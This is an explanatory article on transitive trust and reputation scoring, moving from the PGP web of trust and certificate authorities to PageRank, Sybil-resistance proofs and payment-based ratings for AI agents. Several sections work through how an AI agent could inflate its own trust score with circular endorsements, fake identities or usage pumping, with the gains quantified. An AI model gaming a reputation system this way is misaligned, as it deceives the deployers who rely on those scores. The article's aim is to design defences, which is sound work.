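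A valid key shows only that the named person controls it. A swindler with a genuine passport can get honest people to sign his key as easily as anyone else can. GnuPG's handbook acknowledges that the software uses "trust" for both confidence in a key and confidence in its owner. To avoid confusion, the handbook calls confidence in the key "validity".

### How much of the web could people reach?

*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analysed a December 2009 snapshot of the public keyservers. Of 2.7 million keys, only 325,410 were valid and had given or received a valid signature. About 45,000 of these, or 14%, formed a core in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. The core contained under 2% of all the keys on the servers.

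Even inside the core, GnuPG's five-step limit put many keys out of reach. Three quarters of the core's members could reach at most about 30,500 keys within five steps, and the best-connected member could reach 40,100. These figures are upper bounds, because they assume a user trusts every signer along the way. Most keys in the core had only one or two signatures, fewer than the three GnuPG requires when signers are only marginally trusted, so their owners depended on a single fully trusted signer.

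An endorsement from a well-known organization wasn't enough to bring someone into the core. The German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of those were in the core. The others could receive trust from the core but had no chain of signatures leading back to it. Similarly, an AI agent with one famous endorser would be visible only to deployers who trust that endorser.

About 19% of the keys on the servers had also expired or been revoked by their owners. Leiding and Dähn (2016) tested whether email addresses in the web of trust still worked, which they note earlier methods of measuring trust had never taken into account. A chain of signatures could therefore look intact even if it included people nobody could contact any more.

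### The 2019 flooding

The keyservers let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key and never deleted signatures. In June 2019, unknown attackers used this to flood the keys of two prominent developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Neal (2019) puts the total at hundreds of thousands of added signatures, and Decipher's *OpenPGP certificate attack worries experts* reports nearly 150,000 on one key. Each key grew from tens of kilobytes to tens of megabytes. Hansen, in *SKS Keyserver network attack*, warned that importing a flooded key would very likely break a vulnerable installation in ways that were hard to trace.

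The attack worked even if nobody believed the signatures, because Alice's software had to process endorsements from strangers that she would have ignored. In his own account, *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor mentions earlier cases, including about 5,000 signatures added to another developer's key, and says the problem surprised nobody familiar with the system. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised users to stop using keyservers. By default, a version of GnuPG released that July discarded other people's signatures on keys from keyservers, which stopped the attack.

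A public registry that lets strangers attach permanent reviews to any agent has a similar weakness. On a blockchain, each review costs a transaction fee, so flooding an agent with reviews would be more expensive, but a competitor might still pay.

### Why one bad certificate authority endangered everyone

Websites depend on a more centralized system. A certificate authority is an organization that confirms that a key belongs to a domain, such as google.com. Each browser has a list of authorities it accepts, and for most of the web's history any authority on the list could vouch for any domain.

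Christianson shows how trust spreads through even a simple hierarchy of authorities. Suppose a user wants a stranger's key. The user's local authority doesn't know it and asks the top authority, which asks the stranger's local authority. The user now depends on an authority they may never have heard of. Since anyone in the hierarchy might want anyone else's key, every user has to trust every authority in it. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, says that such a network is only as secure as its weakest link.

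In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates. One of them, issued on 10 July, covered Google's sites, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all Iranian. Few of those users can have heard of DigiNotar, but their browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar was on the list of trusted authorities.

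An Iranian user exposed the fraud in late August by reporting a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in record of which authorities could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't among them. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, which also made its genuine certificates useless, including many that the Dutch government relied on. The company went bankrupt in September.

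When any one of many endorsers is enough, adding endorsers makes it more likely that a false judgement gets through, whereas in a chain it makes it less likely that a correct one does. If a browser accepts certificates from any of 100 authorities, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If the browser required certificates from two separate authorities, an attacker would have to breach both, and the chance of two or more independent breaches is 0.5%. A deployer that admits any agent with a high score in any one of a dozen registries has the same problem as a browser that requires only one certificate.

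### What public logs changed

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates from publicly trusted authorities that lack these promises. The logs are designed to let operators only add entries. A short mathematical fingerprint summarizes everything in the log, so if an operator removed or altered an old entry, the new fingerprint would be inconsistent with earlier ones.

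The owner of a domain can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, although being logged doesn't show that a certificate is genuine. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system in 2018, after further problems there. A false certificate can still do harm before anyone notices it, but the owner no longer has to wait, as in the DigiNotar case, for a victim to report a warning.

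Logs of trust scores would probably catch fewer errors than certificate logs do. Google knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognize a false one immediately. An agent's owner can similarly watch for undeserved low scores, but has no reason to report undeserved high ones, and other readers of the log may not know what the right score is.

### Identity and conduct in AI agents

The Agent Name Service certifies an agent's identity but not its behavior, and its methods come from the web's certificates and logs. In the example on its site, a peer can also confirm that the agent's registration is current and that the agent holds the right key.

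Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, describes a supplier that buys an agent companies use to compare suppliers, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard, argues that the service would let clients verify whether an agent's owner or software had changed. That would alert them to the sale, but it wouldn't show whether the recommendations had become biased. If the supplier changed the recommendations through instructions or data outside the registered software, a check of the software version wouldn't detect the change.

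Agents with good reputations can also pass on bad output from agents with poor ones, a threat that Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They compiled their catalogue of threats with the help of generative AI and expert review, so it shows that the danger is plausible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

Suppose agent B has earned a high trust score by doing its own work with an error rate of 1%. B then starts passing 30% of its jobs to agent C. C gets 20% of those jobs wrong and B catches three quarters of the errors, so 5% of the jobs passed to C reach clients with errors. The error rate for all work delivered under B's name is now 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, more than double what it was, but B's score still reflects the work it did alone.

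Christianson distinguishes reliance from trust. If A relies on B and B relies on C, then A relies on C, whether A knows it or not. But A has to trust C only to the extent that A can't check the result. For example, a client that can verify a finished declaration against the invoices doesn't need an opinion about every agent that worked on it.

### The case for limited transitivity

Refusing all second-hand trust would also make it hard for new agents to get started. A new agent has no record, and it would never get one if every deployer waited for another to go first. For much the same reason, Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to PGP to get a signature from a member of the core as early as possible.

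In *Five Theses on Security Protocols*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Williams (2010) suggested limiting transitive trust to two uses: getting direct trust started, and settings small enough for it to work, such as a single company. The beta system from earlier illustrates the first use. Suppose the freight company counts the broker's endorsement as four successful jobs. The agent then starts with a score of 5/6, or 0.83, instead of 0.50, which might earn it some low-value declarations that an employee checks in full. If it gets only 10 of the first 20 right, the company's own evidence outweighs the endorsement, and the score falls to 15/26, or 0.58, compared with 0.50 if there had been no endorsement.

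An organization can also restrict who may endorse. Debian's volunteers build a free operating system, mostly without a shared employer or office, and need to know whose contributions to accept. Wolf and González Quiroga explain in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* that an open web of trust was insufficient by itself, so Debian maintains a curated one. Curation gives up some openness and gives the curators power, but it limits the damage strangers can do. Without curation, scoring rules that follow endorsements across an open network have to deal with circular endorsements and fake identities.

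Endorsers could also back their endorsements with money. Christianson mentions a scheme called Trust*, in which parties act as underwriters for one another. The broker would promise to compensate the freight company if the agent failed, and an earlier client of the agent would make the same promise to the broker. Each party has to trust only the neighbour who would owe it money, so the chain can grow without anyone relying on a stranger's judgement. The broker would also have a reason to test the agent before vouching for it. However, the guarantors have to be able to pay, and compensation can't undo some harms, such as a leak of private invoices.

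## How can an agent raise its own score through circular endorsements?

Some scoring rules follow endorsements through a whole network, so an endorsement from a highly rated party counts more than one from an unknown party. The best-known is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 for ranking web pages. An agent can exploit such a rule by arranging endorsements that lead back to itself.

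### Scoring by random walk

PageRank treats each link as an endorsement. Imagine someone wandering through a registry from one party to the next. At each step, with probability *d*, they follow one of the current party's endorsements, chosen at random. Otherwise they restart at a party chosen at random from the whole registry. The follow probability *d* is usually 0.85, so a restart happens about every seven steps. A party's score is the share of all steps that the walk spends there. With *N* parties in the registry, and *L*(*u*) for the number of endorsements that *u* gives,

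score(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ score(*u*)/*L*(*u*),

where the sum covers every party *u* that endorses *v*.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 parties, so the average score is 0.1%. The customs broker has a score of 1% and endorses five agents, including the customs agent. The agent gets 0.85 × 1%/5 = 0.17% from the broker and 0.15/1,000 = 0.015% from restarts, for a total of 0.185%.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applied the same idea in 2003 to file-sharing networks, where some peers passed off fake files as real ones. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, replaces negative results with zero, and divides each result by the total. If a peer's results are 10 for Ann, 30 for Ben and −4 for Cal, it gives Ann 25% of its trust, Ben 75% and Cal none. Without the division,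 a malicious peer could rate its accomplices a million each. But because negative results become zero, the method can't distinguish Cal, who sent bad files, from a stranger. Ben's 75% also shows only that he did better than Ann, and both could be mediocre.

The walk follows these percentages and restarts only at trusted seeds, such as the network's designers. A group of colluders that no outsider trusts therefore scores zero. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no seed may belong to such a group. They also assume that peers who provide good files report honestly on others, so they treat good performance as evidence of good recommendations.

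In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, about 10% of downloads were bad when malicious peers acted separately, compared with 5% from honest mistakes when there were no malicious peers. They report that the method also worked well when up to 70% of peers colluded. However, in the version meant for real networks, peers compute one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote. A colluding group with more than 40% of the network could therefore influence the scores directly, and the 10% figure doesn't reflect that risk.

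High scores can also reinforce themselves when everyone is honest. In a simulation of 20 honest peers who always downloaded from the highest-scoring peer available, one peer was on course to become the source for almost every file it had. A different peer led in each run, so the lead was largely luck. When peers instead chose sources with probabilities proportional to their scores, and gave peers with a score of zero a 10% chance, the same peer supplied only 8% of downloads. This random selection is much like the random second trials that could help wrongly rejected agents.

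### A circle of two

Suppose the customs agent stops endorsing anyone except one accomplice, and the accomplice endorses only the agent. Whenever the walk reaches the agent, it returns two steps later unless it restarts first. The chance of returning is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The walk may then go round again, so each arrival produces on average

1 + 0.7225 + 0.7225² + … = 1/(1 − 0.7225) ≈ 3.6 visits.

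This is the same sum as in the double-counting example, with a loop gain of 0.7225. If the agent's earlier endorsements never led back to it, its score can rise to 3.6 times its original value with no new outside support. In the example, the score goes from 0.185% to 0.67%. The accomplice's own share of restarts raises it further to 0.71%, about what the agent would have with three more endorsements like the broker's.

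Longer circles bring smaller gains, up to 2.6 times for three parties and 1.8 times for five. Endorsing parties outside the circle also reduces the gain. If the agent and the accomplice each endorsed nine other parties as well, the chance of returning directly would fall to 0.7225/100, and the gain would be under 1%. Two firms that endorse each other among many others therefore barely distort their scores.

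Trusted seeds stop a circle of endorsements from creating a score out of nothing, but the circle can still multiply a score that comes from outside. If one honest party endorses the agent, the random walk can enter the circle and go round it. The agent could earn that endorsement by doing good work for a while.

### Counting only the first arrival

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, proposed ignoring the return visits. Their score is the probability that a walk, starting from a restart, reaches the agent before the next restart. It is closely related to PageRank:

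PageRank = (1 − *d*) × (chance of reaching the agent before a restart) / (chance of restarting before returning to it).

The agent's own endorsements can change only the denominator. Before the circle existed, the walk never returned to the agent without restarting, so the denominator was 1 and the chance of reaching the agent was 0.185%/0.15 = 1.23%. The circle cuts the denominator to 0.2775, which accounts for the 3.6-fold rise. Hopcroft and Sheldon's score uses only the chance of reaching the agent, which the agent can't change by choosing whom to endorse.

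There are also proven limits on how much an agent can affect others. It can lower a rival's score by withdrawing an endorsement, but only by the share of walks that reached the rival through the agent. So an agent can't use its own endorsements to overtake any party whose score is at least twice its own. For example, an agent at 1.23% could not overtake one at 2.5%.

Fake identities can still help, because a walk may restart at one of them. Suppose the customs agent creates fakes that endorse only the agent, and it endorses only them. In the registry of 1,000 honest parties, its scores would be:

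| Fake identities | PageRank | Chance of being reached before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185% | 1.23% |
| 1 | 0.71% | 1.32% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 43% |

The first fake nearly quadruples the agent's PageRank but raises the other score by only about 7%. A thousand fakes make the agent dominate under either rule. Hopcroft and Sheldon argue that the web is so large that an attacker would need a great many fakes to have much effect. But a new agent registry may be much smaller, and creating identities there can be cheap, as the 182 registered in one Ethereum transaction suggest.

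In general, if fakes receive a share *ρ* of all restarts, they can raise an agent's score from *s* to at most (1 − *ρ*)*s* + *ρ*. A registry can therefore limit the damage by giving new identities a small share. If restarts go only to trusted seeds, *ρ* is zero and the fakes add nothing. (Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman had already proved that a broad class of scoring rules, including this one, can't rule out gains from fakes altogether.)

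### What trusted seeds cost

Trusted seeds block fake identities but make scores depend on which parties are chosen as seeds. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton et al., 2018) studies this trade-off as a game between a registry and a spammer. The spammer can create identities for free and choose whom they endorse. It can also take over existing parties, except the trusted ones, at a cost.

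A rule's spam resistance is the highest ratio of cost to score that the registry can force on the spammer. Cost is expressed as a fraction of the cost of acquiring every untrusted party, and score is the spammer's share of the total score.

PageRank with uniform restarts has zero resistance. Suppose the spammer copies all 1,000 parties and all their endorsements. The copy is identical to the original network, so a rule with no trusted parties specified in advance can't distinguish them. One of the two must receive at least half of the total score, and it could be the copy. The spammer would then gain that score without taking over any party. The same argument applies to Hopcroft and Sheldon's score if restarts are uniform.

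Restarting the walk only at a trusted seed gives much better protection. A spammer who takes over a party can keep the walk among its own identities until the next restart, which takes 1/0.15 = 6.7 steps on average. Taking over a party with a score of 1% can therefore give the spammer at most about 6.7% of the total score. Farach-Colton and colleagues emphasize that a good scoring rule isn't enough by itself. The registry also has to make high-scoring parties hard to take over, for instance by watching them more closely.

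However, the seed gets far too high a score. Suppose all 1,000 parties endorse one another, so that each deserves 0.1% of the total score. A single seed gets at least 15% just from restarts, 150 times what it deserves. Farach-Colton and colleagues call this kind of error "distortion", defined as the largest factor by which a party's score differs from what it would be if the walk never restarted, ignoring parties whose scores are negligible. In most networks, parties close to the seed also benefit. A registry could avoid spam completely by scoring only the seeds, but deployers would then learn nothing about any other agent.

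Their solution, Min-PPR, calculates the scores separately from each of several seeds, keeps each party's lowest score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two seeds in the example, each seed gets about 15% when the walk restarts at that seed and 0.085% when it restarts at the other. Every other party gets 0.085% both times. Everyone's lowest score is therefore 0.085%, which rescales to the correct 0.1%. According to Farach-Colton and colleagues, Google used this version of PageRank for its search engine.

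They proved that Min-PPR has low distortion for most choices of seeds if the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started. In a network of 1,000 parties, ten seeds drawn at random in proportion to PageRank would be enough with 99.9% probability. Clustered seeds can fail because they inflate the same neighbours. The guaranteed spam resistance is lower than with one seed by a factor of three times the number of seeds, which is 30 for ten seeds.

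The proofs don't cover a small registry with the usual settings. For 1,000 parties, the distortion theorem requires restarts to be rarer than about one in 2,100 steps, even if the starting point stops mattering after a single step. PageRank normally restarts about every seven steps. With such rare restarts, a spammer could hold the walk for thousands of steps, so the guarantee against spam would offer little protection. Min-PPR may well work better than the proofs guarantee, but an agent registry would have to test that.

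The registry also shouldn't set the restart probability from the number of identities it sees, because a spammer could then lower that probability just by creating more identities (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019, *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*).

### PageRank for AI agents

For AI agents, a call from one agent to another can take the place of a link. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose AgentRank-UC, which combines a ranking by usage with one by competence. Callers report how many calls they made and how well those calls went. Krishanamachari and Rajesh warn of "usage pumping", in which agents repeatedly call one another to appear popular. AgentRank-UC converts each agent's calls into shares, so two agents that already call only each other gain nothing from extra calls, although they still form a two-party circle.

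The proposed defences include signed reports, optional call counts from the agents that received the calls, and limited influence for new identities. The call counts can expose a caller who reports calls to an honest agent that never happened. They won't expose two colluders who report the same number, and who can also report that every call went well, so random audits of 1–5% of the relationships between agents would have to catch much of the collusion. Krishanamachari and Rajesh report that the combined ranking outperformed either part alone in simulations and resisted manipulation by fake identities.

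*TrustFlow* (March 2026), whose author works at the agent company robutler.ai, also adapts PageRank, and it adds a term for reputation from outside the platform. Leaving out its separate treatment of topics, the rule is

new score(*v*) = *d* × (score passed on by agents that interact with *v*) + (1 − *d*) × *T*(*v*) + *C*(*v*).

*T*(*v*) is a starting score based on the agent's public content. *C*(*v*) covers outside signals such as the standing of its website, curated endorsements and its reputation on other platforms.

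The rule multiplies *T* by 0.15 but adds *C* in full. Suppose the customs agent arrives with one unit of imported reputation. It passes up to 0.85 of that to the agents it interacts with, they pass on up to 0.7225, and so on, so the platform's total can grow by as much as 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 units. The increase may be smaller because interactions outside an agent's field pass on less. Most of it may go to other agents, unless the chain of interactions leads back to the customs agent.

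The author defends this choice because it lets a platform set the strength of outside signals independently of *d*. He also offers a version that multiplies *C* by 1 − *d*, which cancels the amplification.

TrustFlow's tests used 50 agents in eight fields, two of them malicious. For each of ten queries, the author counted how many of the top five agents belonged to the right field.

| Attack | Share of top-five results in the right field |
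|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Two agents boost each other and call agents in another field | 78% |
| Two agents boost each other and call agents in their own field | 74% |
| An agent passes reputation through a clean intermediary | 78% |
| Five finance agents form a circle | 80% |

Ten queries give 50 results, so the largest loss, four percentage points, is two results. The measure also can't show whether a dishonest agent displaced an honest one in the same field. If the finance agents' circle pushed them to the top of a finance query, all five would count as correct. More reassuringly, the malicious agents stayed in the bottom 30% of the overall ranking. But the paper's argument that a five-agent circle is harmless because each trip around it retains only 44% of the reputation is incomplete, since in ordinary PageRank such a circle can still raise its members' scores by a factor of 1.8.

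None of the attacks tampered with imported reputation, so the tests don't show what happens when *C* is wrong.

### Two platforms that import each other's scores

Imported reputation can create a loop between platforms even if no agent cheats. The following calculation illustrates such a loop, though there seem to be no reports of one between real platforms.

Suppose two identical platforms use TrustFlow's rule, list the same agents and pass on reputation without loss. Each would reach a total of *T* from its own evidence. Each also imports a fraction *k* of the other's total, without first rescaling the scores to a fixed sum. If both settle at a total of *X*, the import is *kX*, which the rule multiplies by 1/(1 − *d*). Therefore

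*X* = *T* + *kX*/(1 − *d*), and *X* = *T*/(1 − *k*/(1 − *d*)).

The table shows the result for *d* = 0.85, along with the version of the rule that multiplies imports by 1 − *d*.

| Fraction *k* that each platform imports | Total when imports count in full | Total when the rule scales imports down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 × *T* | 1.05 × *T* |
| 0.10 | 3 × *T* | 1.11 × *T* |
| 0.12 | 5 × *T* | 1.14 × *T* |
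| 0.14 | 15 × *T* | 1.16 × *T* |
| 0.15 | Grows without limit | 1.18 × *T* |

When two platforms each import a tenth of the other's total, both totals triple. At *k* = 0.10, a change on one platform is multiplied by 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 when it reaches the other and by 0.67 again when it returns, so the loop gain is 0.44. That gain alone would raise the totals only 1.8 times. They triple because each platform also amplifies the other's original evidence.

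The limit gets stricter as more platforms are added. If four platforms each imported a fraction *k* from each of the other three, their totals would grow indefinitely at *k* = 0.05.

An operator might also miss the growth at first. With two platforms and *k* = 0.14, the totals would take more than thirty exchanges to come within 10% of their final value, and each platform's own calculation would converge normally every time. TrustFlow's proof that scores converge treats *C* as fixed, so it doesn't cover imports that grow in response to the platform's own scores.

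Normalization removes the runaway growth. If each platform rescales its scores to add up to 1 before exporting them, the total it exports can't grow. But a two-party circle can still raise its members' scores by lowering other parties' scores, as it can in PageRank, where scores always add up to 1.

Normalization also gives imported scores more weight than *k* suggests. At *k* = 0.10, the imported scores add 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 to a platform whose own evidence adds up to 1. After rescaling, they make up 0.67/1.67 = 40% of the total.

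Suppose the customs agent's record on platform A would earn it 1% of A's total, and it has no record on platform B. If we ignore interactions between agents, its final score on A is 0.6 × 1% plus 0.4 times its score on B, and its score on B is 0.4 times its score on A. The agent ends up with 0.71% on A and 0.29% on B. About a sixth of its score on A comes from A's own evidence, returned through B. A deployer that checks both platforms would find two favourable scores, although B has never observed the agent.

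TrustFlow also has a normalized version, which gives every agent the same total reputation and lets only the mix of topics differ. This stops any agent from accumulating more reputation than the others, but it also gives a customs agent with a thousand good jobs the same total as one with three. The 78% baseline in the attack tests matches this version's result, while the unnormalized version scored 72%. The tests therefore seem to have used the normalized version, in which reputation can't build up.

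## Can a scoring rule withstand fake identities?

A scoring rule can limit what an attacker gains from fake identities, but only if it starts from someone the reader already trusts. The forty reviewers behind the customs agent's score of 91 could all be the agent's owner. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur described this problem for computer networks with no central operator. These networks guard against faulty or hostile machines by relying on several at once, which doesn't help if one attacker controls them all. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having similar computing resources.

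### Copying the whole network

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric scoring rule can withstand fake identities. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on who the parties are. Tran, Min and colleagues explain in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating* that the proof relies on copying the honest network, the same attack that defeats PageRank with uniform restarts.

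Suppose a port operator and a bank both endorse the customs broker, which gives the broker the top score in a registry. An attacker registers three identities and has two of them endorse the third. The two groups have the same pattern of endorsements, so a symmetric rule, which ignores names, must give the attacker's third identity the broker's score, even though nobody outside the attacker's group has endorsed it.

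A rule that gave every agent the same score would be immune to fake identities, but useless. Plain averages and usage counts are also symmetric, so they are vulnerable.

Each deployer can solve this by acting as its own trusted seed and calculating scores from its own viewpoint. The attacker can copy the freight company along with everyone else, but the company knows which of the two it is, and none of its endorsements lead to the copy. The drawback is that an agent no longer has a single score. A deployer with different partners would calculate a different score, and it would have little use for the freight company's score unless it trusted the freight company.

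### Maximum flow and cuts

Many rules of this kind treat trust like water flowing through pipes. Each endorsement has a limited capacity, and an agent's score is the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can reach the agent from the party doing the scoring.

Suppose the freight company trusts the broker up to $30 and the port operator up to $10. The broker endorses the customs agent up to $20, and the port operator endorses it up to $15. At most $20 can flow through the broker and $10 through the port operator, so the agent's score is $30.

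If every path between the company and the agent uses at least one endorsement from a given set, the flow can't exceed that set's total capacity. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest such total. For fake identities, the relevant set is the cut, which consists of all the endorsements from honest parties to the attacker's identities.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which two endorsements, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest parties to an attacker. The attacker creates four fakes and links them with endorsements of 1,000 each. The flow into the attacker's region still can't exceed 20, even with four million fakes. But the limit depends on honest parties' judgement, because one careless endorsement of 500 would raise it to 520.

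### Value, rank and total

Cheng and Friedman distinguished two kinds of protection against fake identities. A rule protects a score's value if an attacker can't use fakes to get any of its identities a higher score than it would have had without the fakes. A rule protects rank if an attacker can't use fakes to overtake a party that was ahead of it.

Under maximum flow, an attacker can't use fake identities to get a higher score, because the fakes are all behind the same cut as the attacker. It does seem able to use them to improve its rank, although Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say otherwise in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Suppose the company endorses the customs agent with a capacity of 5, and the agent endorses a rival with a capacity of 5. The rival also gets 2 by another route, so it leads by 7 to 5. If the agent withdraws its endorsement and has a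 fake identity endorse the rival instead, the rival's score drops to 2, because nobody endorses the fake. The agent then leads by 5 to 2.

Neither kind of protection limits what the fakes can gain together. If the company's endorsement of an agent has a capacity of 10, and the agent endorses 100 fakes, each fake can have a score of 10. No single score is too high, but the fakes could take 100 jobs and do all of them badly.

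The computer scientists Sven Seuken and David Parkes studied this problem in file-sharing networks, where members do work for one another and members' scores determine who gets help. Suppose Jan does ten units of work for Ian, then reports that three members she invented each did ten units for her. If Ian trusts her reports, each fake member can get work from him, and Jan can keep inventing more.

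Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, set out to prove that no reasonable rule prevents attacks using fake identities. They counted a rule as reasonable if it ignored names and members with no dealings, let one favourable report raise a stranger's score, and gave nobody a reason to misreport their own dealings. Under any such rule, they argued, some attack is "strongly beneficial", meaning that the attacker receives work without doing any, or that the ratio of work received to work done grows without limit.

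Stannat and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. Seuken and Parkes had not counted the work Jan first had to do for Ian. Once that work is counted, the attack in the proof yields only a limited return. According to Stannat and colleagues, Seuken and Parkes agreed.

The impossibility holds again under the stronger condition that adding another fake doesn't lower the scores of the earlier ones. Jan can then multiply her fakes without doing more work. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had reached a similar conclusion that took into account the work an attack requires. If one member's recommendation can get help for any number of newcomers, strongly beneficial attacks are unavoidable. If it has to work for only one newcomer, a rule can prevent these attacks by using up Ian's trust in Jan as the people she recommends get help, though smaller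 gains remain possible.

Stannat and colleagues also found sufficient conditions to keep the ratio of gain to cost finite. The most important one limits the combined score of fakes with the same endorser to what one of them would score alone. They concede that a finite ratio is a loose requirement. The limit also hurts honest newcomers, because ten real agents with one endorser in common look exactly like ten fakes and have to share a single agent's score.

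These results apply only partly to AI agents. In the file-sharing models, getting help lowers a member's score, but an AI agent's trust score doesn't usually fall when the agent gets a job. A fake agent could therefore keep exploiting a good score until a client reported a failure.

SumUp, a system that Tran and colleagues built for websites where users vote on content, directly limits the total number of votes that fake accounts can cast. It calculates a single flow from a trusted vote collector to all the voters, and each voter can receive at most one unit. If honest users have endorsed an attacker five times, and each endorsement has a capacity of one, the attacker can cast at most five votes, however many accounts they have.

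The same limit would block many honest votes, because their paths to the collector share a few links. SumUp therefore gives links near the collector more capacity. The collector hands out a fixed number of tickets, and each user keeps one and passes the rest outward. A link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that pass along it. In tests on real social networks, SumUp collected more than 80% of honest votes while holding attackers to about one vote per endorsement. But an attacker close to the collector could get more votes through, so SumUp also reduces the capacity of links that have carried bad votes.

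### Anduin: ratings from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces endorsements with payments, which are harder to fake because they cost money. The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. They used records from x402, a protocol in which a web server answers a request with a price and the buyer's software pays it. Their data cover 66 million payments on 16 blockchains from March to August 2026. The payments total only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

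Suppose the freight company pays for a tariff database, and an importer pays for both the database and a customs agent. Anduin follows the route from the freight company to the database, then to the importer, then to the agent. It rates only agents at the end of such a route. An attacker's fake identities can pay one another any amount, but they can get onto a route only by paying a provider that the freight company already uses.

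Ramji and colleagues tried three ways of turning routes into a rating. Suppose the freight company has paid the database $4. One importer has paid the database and the agent $8 each, and a second importer has paid them $1 each.

- The flow rule uses the ordinary maximum flow. The company's $4 is the narrowest point, so the rating is 4.
- The sum rule lets each importer use the company's $4 separately. The first importer contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, for a rating of 5.
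- The amplified rule multiplies the company's $4 by the number of importers who have paid both providers, then calculates the flow. This gives a rating of 8.

The flow rule is the strictest, but in the tests it produced ties among agents for 78% of the buyers, so it was a poor guide to choosing an agent.

All three rules guarantee that if an attacker spends *m* dollars at providers the buyer already uses, its agent's rating can't exceed *m*, no matter how many fakes it creates. The proof uses a cut. Every route to the attacker's agent passes through a payment from one of its fakes to an honest provider, and those payments add up to *m*.

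To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. They could do this for 813 buyers, with an average of 381 candidates each. The amplified rule ranked the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers when it used the logarithm of the amount paid, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of each provider's buyers. Collaborative filtering, which counts how many buyers who share a provider with the buyer in question have paid the candidate, was right for 23.2%. The difference is only about three buyers, so Anduin's advantage over collaborative filtering is in the cost of manipulation.

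The next table shows the least an attacker would have to spend to reach first place, or the top ten, for all 813 buyers. The accuracy figures and the costs both use dollar amounts plus transaction fees, so the amplified rule's accuracy is 22.8% instead of 23.6%.

| Rule | Right provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
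| Spending by buyers with a provider in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, flow rule | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, sum rule | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Anduin, amplified rule | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. Reaching first place would cost an attacker 20% of that under the amplified rule and 0.9% under collaborative filtering. First place would cost even more under the simple count, because the attacker would have to overtake one extremely popular provider, but a place in the top ten would cost only $848.

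A top-ten place may be enough for an attacker if buyers look beyond the first result, and under the amplified rule it costs 2.8% of the buyers' spending. Large buyers are also cheap targets. The biggest had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach first place on its list for $291. A dishonest provider could easily earn that back, although it is far more than the $1.86 that first place would cost under collaborative filtering.

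### AgentValve: a limit on each payment

AgentValve is a payment system that limits how much honest buyers can lose. Each endorsement has a dollar capacity, and a buyer can pay a provider only if enough unused capacity connects them. When a payment goes through, the system reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it. A hundred fake identities behind one $10 endorsement therefore can't each collect $10 at the same time.

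The buyer's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved capacity. Suppose the freight company pays the customs agent $5 through the broker. If the company is satisfied, the system releases the reserved $5 and adds a direct endorsement of $5 from the company to the agent. If the company gives neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, the system only releases the capacity. Negative feedback destroys the $5 of capacity on every link of the route, including the broker's endorsement of the agent.

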